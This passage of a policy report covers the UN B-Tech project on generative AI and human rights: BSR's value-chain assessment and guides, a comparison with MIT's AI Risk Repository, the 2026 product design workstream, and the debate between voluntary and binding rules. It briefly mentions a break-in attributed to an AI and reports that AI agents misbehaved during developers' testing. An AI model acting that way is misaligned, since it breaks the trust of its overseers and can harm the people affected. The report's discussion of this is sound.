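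Amnesty also argues that companies chose to build models this way and had alternatives. It points to small language models, which developers often train on local or industry-specific data. These show that some generative AI can do without mass scraping, but Amnesty describes them as highly specialised, so they don't show that a general-purpose chatbot could.

B-Tech worried that developers might restrict expression by filtering the *output* of generative AI too broadly. Amnesty International warns that social media platforms now use language models to help moderate what people write, and that mistranslation may lead platforms to remove or suppress posts in languages other than English. The danger is plausible, but the source Amnesty cites for it in its summary is a 2019 report on automated moderation, which predates these tools.

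Amnesty's study also covers a harm missing from the taxonomy. Larger models need more data centres, energy and water, and Amnesty finds that communities in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what it calls the Global Majority bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Governments have raised the same concern. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany describes Resolution 63/15, the Human Rights Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights, adopted on 6 October 2026. Its list of what AI may harm is close to B-Tech's, covering discrimination, privacy, expression, public affairs, violence and labour standards, but it adds the environment. States could easily have arrived at this list without B-Tech, since both drew on the same treaties. McGowan told UNRIC that "various actors" working to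 implement the EU's AI Act had used the taxonomy, but did not name them.

### Comparison with a list of hazards

Most AI risk taxonomies start from what can go wrong with a system. The largest collection of them is the AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They wanted to address inconsistent terminology, since the same word can describe different problems and different words can describe the same problem. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth and current version, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

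The repository classifies each risk by subject and by cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions. OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* lists misinformation, privacy and security, and misuse by malicious actors among these areas. The classification by cause covers whether a human or the AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system was deployed.

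If a man turns a former colleague's holiday photo into a sexual image, the MIT repository would class this as deliberate misuse by a human after deployment. That points an engineer to the product's filters and to who has access to it. B-Tech's taxonomy puts the same event under physical and psychological harm, and arguably under privacy too, which protects a person's honour and reputation. This focuses on the woman in the photo and what she could claim, but is little help in deciding which part of the product to fix.

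The MIT scheme also fits the Hugging Face break-in better, because it has a category for risks where the AI itself is the responsible party. Domino and Weedon would probably see a danger in that category, since it can hide the people who designed the test. They accept that sorting risks by cause may help to find places to intervene along the value chain, but object that technical categories tend to lead to technical solutions. A company could reasonably use the MIT repository to identify what might go wrong and B-Tech's taxonomy to identify who would be hurt. B-Tech's taxonomy is a poor substitute for the repository in the first task, because it has only 49 examples, all from the technology of 2023, while the repository has grown from about 700 risks in 2024 to more than 1,700.

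## Engagement with AI developers and its results, 2024 to 2026

In February 2025, BSR, which had collaborated on B-Tech's 2023 papers, tried to give companies the instructions they still needed to act on the papers' argument. It published a human rights assessment of the whole generative AI value chain and eight guides for "responsible AI" staff, the people inside companies who assess and audit AI products and write policies for them. BSR called B-Tech's papers the "theoretical foundation" of this work, and B-Tech gave input on both the assessment and the guides.

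### BSR's assessment of the value chain

BSR assessed an entire industry, whereas human rights assessments often cover a single product or policy. It drew on desk research, confidential assessments of generative AI products from the previous two years, and interviews with people from research, civil society and companies at every point of the value chain. BSR checked for effects on the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two covenants, the core labour conventions and six other UN treaties on subjects such as torture, disability and migrant workers. It then sorted the risks into six groups: equality, access to information, privacy, bodily integrity, freedom of thought, and economic, social and cultural rights.

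BSR thanked staff of OpenAI, Google and the OECD by name, along with two civil society organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. It described the outsiders it consulted as academics, technical experts, responsible AI practitioners and digital rights groups. Relying on experts was partly unavoidable, because nobody could interview a fair sample of the billions of people generative AI may affect. But some affected groups are much easier to find, such as the workers who label training data, and BSR did not list these workers among the people it consulted.

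BSR also left out suppliers of hardware and infrastructure. This kept the project manageable but excluded data centres, whose energy and water use Amnesty International later counted among the harms of generative AI.

The UNGPs' severity test proved hard to apply at this scale. So many people use generative AI that almost any harm is likely to have a very large scope, so scope does little to distinguish risks. The gravity of a harm and whether it can be undone depend on the situation, and BSR could discuss both only at a high level. BSR also found likelihood less informative for a whole value chain than for a specific product. A company therefore cannot rely on BSR's assessment to set its priorities and has to repeat the assessment for each product.

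The more useful findings concern how companies depend on each other. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, one company may have to update the app's safety filters, another may have to fine-tune the foundation model again, and a third may have to clean the dataset. Developers and deployers also have to share information with each other. A business that deploys a chatbot will often notice a problem first but may have no contact with the developer who could fix it.

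### The practitioner guides

BSR's *Overview of the Responsible AI Practitioner Guides* (2025) says that readers need no specialist knowledge of human rights. The guides introduce the subject, then cover governance, impact assessment, risk mitigation, consultation, policies and their enforcement, disclosure, and remedy. The guide to impact assessment is the longest, because BSR thinks human rights work offers the most specific advice on that topic. It explains how companies can build human rights questions into the risk assessments they already carry out, rather than set up a separate procedure.

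BSR said companies had a legal reason to read the guides, because legislators were adding human rights requirements to AI rules. The most notable were the risk assessment provisions in the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The AI Act requires organisations deploying certain high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, so staff with no background in human rights might soon have to write such an assessment.

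BSR also reported that practitioners who tried human rights methods found that the methods significantly improved their work. BSR gave no figures to support this impression, and it is a consultancy that sells this kind of advice.

### Evidence on company conduct

There is little public evidence from this period about whether companies changed their practices. In February 2025, BSR acknowledged a few published assessments, including Microsoft's, in its main document, but wrote in the overview of its guides that there had been no fully public ones. Either way, outsiders had very little to read fifteen months after B-Tech's papers.

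None of this shows that B-Tech had an effect, because BSR did not compare companies before and after 2023, or compare those that had worked with the project to those that had not. The shortage of published assessments doesn't prove that B-Tech failed, either, because companies may have kept theirs private, as some of BSR's clients did.

Companies have kept talking to the project. A Google representative sat on a panel with B-Tech at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, according to the transcript of IGF's *Incorporating human rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). At a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, industry speakers said human rights considerations were moving from policy commitments into the daily work of product teams. If that is right, it is the change B-Tech has wanted since 2021, when it chose product decisions as a theme for the Community of Practice, its closed forum for companies.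 But the organisers' summary of the meeting gives no example of a company, product or decision that changed.

B-Tech has also approached companies through their shareholders. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* (2026) describes a session in Tokyo on 22 April 2026, where investors, officials, academics and campaigners discussed what investors can do about human rights risks in AI. B-Tech had held similar consultations in New York, São Paulo and Seoul. An investor can ask a company for information that the UN has no power to demand, but a developer with plenty of other willing investors can refuse the request.

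### The 2026 workstream on product design

B-Tech and BSR launched a new line of work at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on 8 July 2026, in the opening session of a day of meetings on AI governance. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 people attended that day, 70 of them from civil society and 17 from industry.

The "B-Tech 2.0 AI Product Design Workstream" covers products that companies build by customising or fine-tuning foundation models. It aims to give product teams practical tools for human rights due diligence and to help civil society organisations take part while products are still being designed. B-Tech and BSR plan to release a practical guide and a set of one-page briefs in early 2027, and to hold further consultations.

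Participants asked for a process within the UNGPs, not a separate one alongside them. They also wanted companies to write human rights requirements into technical product specifications. For instance, a chatbot's specification could set a maximum error rate for each language it supports, so that the team could not launch it based on its English results alone. Participants added that if the data used to train and test a system do not represent the people who will use it, the developer has no scientific basis for claiming that it works for them.

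*Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), by the think tank Research ICT Africa, whose director Pria Chetty spoke on the panel, explains why the design stage matters so much outside the countries where most developers work. Most AI products that reach African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere, and their designers did not have local laws, data or labour markets in mind. Due diligence then becomes a compliance exercise that the company finishes before the product arrives. Chetty argued that a product can comply fully where it was designed "and still fail the community that receives it". She wanted local regulators to do more. Data protection authorities could limit the purposes for which companies collect data, and competition authorities could examine how a new AI product affects local jobs.

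The workstream changes B-Tech's emphasis, which in 2023 was on the developers of advanced foundation models, whose due diligence was supposed to give everyone else a basis for managing risk. The new focus follows fairly naturally from BSR's conclusion that a foundation model developer cannot foresee most uses and should not try to block every potential harm. By contrast, a team building a recruitment tool knows that it will affect job applicants and can ask how the tool's mistakes would affect them.

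However, that team did not choose the data for the underlying model, decide whether to release the model openly, or test it for dangerous abilities. If B-Tech now puts most of its effort into downstream products, it will have less to offer on the decisions that alarmed people most in 2026. The workstream still partly covers the large developers, since they also build products on their own models, and the guide may yet address them in that role.

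### Start-ups in Asia

B-Tech held another session the same afternoon, on AI start-ups in Asia and their relationship with large technology companies. Under the UNGPs, the responsibility to respect human rights applies to companies of every size. But a start-up may rent its computing power, foundation model and sales platform from the same few large companies, and have no staff who have ever carried out due diligence.

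Participants therefore wanted the large companies to share tools, expertise, mentoring and testing resources. They urged governments to invest in public digital infrastructure and open-source tools for checking AI systems, and to consider human rights when buying AI. They thought international organisations could support networks of experts and technical standards that connect the UNGPs with engineering. They also welcomed the idea of further workshops, including some to bring together Swiss companies and Asian start-ups.

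These requests are sensible, but the Global Network Initiative does not report that any large company promised to meet them. The session also revealed a problem for the product design workstream, which is that many companies that customise foundation models are small. A guide written for a well-staffed product team at Google may be of little use to a five-person company in Jakarta. Small companies would probably benefit more from suppliers that documented their models properly.

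### Action elsewhere in the UN

While B-Tech worked on guidance for companies, other parts of the UN focused on governments and on organisations that use AI without developing it. In 2025, the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, reported to the Council on AI that states and businesses buy or deploy (A/HRC/59/53). The Working Group described the uptake of AI as rapid and "mainly unregulated", with high potential to harm a variety of rights, and cited B-Tech in a footnote.

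The Working Group also saw states moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to a statement published by ReliefWeb. It found the new laws fragmented, with broad exceptions, no agreed definitions and limited involvement of civil society, and thought they neglected the perspective of the global South. The Working Group's subject complements B-Tech's, because a welfare office that buys an unsuitable system can do serious harm even if the developer did its own due diligence well.

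OHCHR published its report on states' duties on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). OHCHR asked states to carry out continuous due diligence of their own and recommended public registers of the AI systems that governments use, independent impact assessments, and a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions. CADE adds that OHCHR wants states to refrain from using certain systems, or to ban them, where they cannot effectively reduce a serious risk. OHCHR also called for due diligence requirements on companies across the supply chain, including the infrastructure providers that BSR had left out.

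Türk had made a similar demand in plainer language in a February interview with UN News (2026). He wanted companies to assess the human rights impact of AI tools when designing, launching and marketing them. He compared AI with medicines, which companies may have to test for a long time before selling them.

The UN rights chief's tone hardened after several developers reported over the summer that AI agents had misbehaved during testing. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk to humanity. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that he called for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and said he would write to AI companies within days. According to Stanciuc, he also wanted countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines for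 the technology.

The open letter followed on 14 September. Türk wrote it as High Commissioner, and it is not a B-Tech document, but it bears directly on the project's approach. He called voluntary self-regulation by the developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) "nowhere near sufficient". According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked the countries that host these developers to verify what their systems can do, require companies to report serious incidents, and make human rights due diligence mandatory. He named the United States and China as being at the forefront and urged them to align their rules so that neither would gain from weaker ones.

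Türk addressed the letter to companies as well as states, but most of his specific demands were for states. AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him asking both to "mobilise urgently through multilateral fora" and agree on a way to govern frontier models under human rights law, a request that companies could meet by taking part in more meetings.

The two reports of Türk's letter, both from the day he sent it, include no reply from a company. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development so that safeguards could keep up. He proposed outside evaluation of models and closer coordination between companies and between governments, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI backed him. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments regulate as well. The companies' support for Amodei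 shows that they accepted some outside scrutiny in principle, but it did not answer Türk's letter or commit them to human rights due diligence.

### Voluntary standards or binding law

Türk's letter intensified a long-running dispute about the UNGPs. One argument against relying on them is that B-Tech can advise developers that want advice but has no power over those that don't, and careful companies may lose business to careless ones. Remedy is another weak point. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business argues that existing corporate and regulatory frameworks rarely guarantee a remedy to people harmed by AI. It also distinguishes transparency, which means giving out information, from accountability, a legal and institutional relationship in which companies have to answer for harm.

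The Community of Practice meets in private, and OHCHR has held other discussions on similar terms. The Global Network Initiative's *OHCHR and GNI Workshop on Private Sector Leadership in Human Rights-Aligned Standard-Setting* describes a workshop held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. An outsider who learns that "a company" has improved its testing cannot check the claim or hold anyone to it. Even participants in the July 2026 meetings complained that multilateral AI governance had created places to talk but was not open about how contributions affected the outcome.

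Binding alternatives to the voluntary approach include compulsory due diligence, which Türk and OHCHR recommend that states adopt, and bans on particular uses of AI. At a July session on red lines that OHCHR helped to organise, participants wanted prohibitions or moratoriums on uses of AI that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. They also thought policymakers should act on documented harms without waiting for scientific consensus.

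A third proposal is a treaty on business and human rights, which states have been negotiating since the Human Rights Council started the process in 2014. Türk reaffirmed his support for the talks in November 2025, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025). A treaty could give victims stronger rights across borders, but it would bind only the states that ratified it, so it would do little about frontier AI if the United States and China stayed out.

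Defenders of the UNGPs can reply that critics misdescribe them, because the "smart mix" includes mandatory measures, which the UN has also promoted. The 2024 UN Forum on Business and Human Rights took the smart mix as its theme and drew nearly 4,000 participants from 156 countries. GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a summary by a Geneva human rights organisation, lists mandatory due diligence and access to remedy among the main subjects. On this view, B-Tech's guidance prepares companies for laws and gives legislators a tested model to copy. Research ICT Africa reports that the OECD's representative made a related argument at the July launch, saying that companies already have the due diligence framework they need but that it lacks consistent implementation and enforcement.

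This argument is a good defence of the UNGPs as a standard, but a weaker defence of leaving a company to apply them alone in a country that has not passed the binding laws meant to accompany voluntary measures.

There is also a practical argument for closed meetings, since company staff are unlikely to discuss an unsolved problem in front of journalists, competitors and potential litigants. BSR could describe how suppliers, developers and deployers affect one another partly because companies had let it see products in confidence, and it published some of what it learned as guides. Secrecy is easier to justify when it leads to public guidance like this, and would be easier still if participating companies also reported, under their own names, what they had changed.

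Supporters of the UNGPs can also cite the law. In November 2025 Türk pointed to recent rulings in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia, where judges had accepted that a company may have to answer for abuses connected with its own operations, its suppliers or its treatment of the environment. He also announced an OHCHR helpdesk to advise governments, companies and civil society (UN News, 2025). The rulings weaken the claim that corporate responsibility for human rights has no legal force, although the UN News report does not mention a case about AI. The EU's AI Act deals directly with AI, but its "fundamental rights" come from the EU's own charter, and legislators could have required an assessment of them without B-Tech's help.
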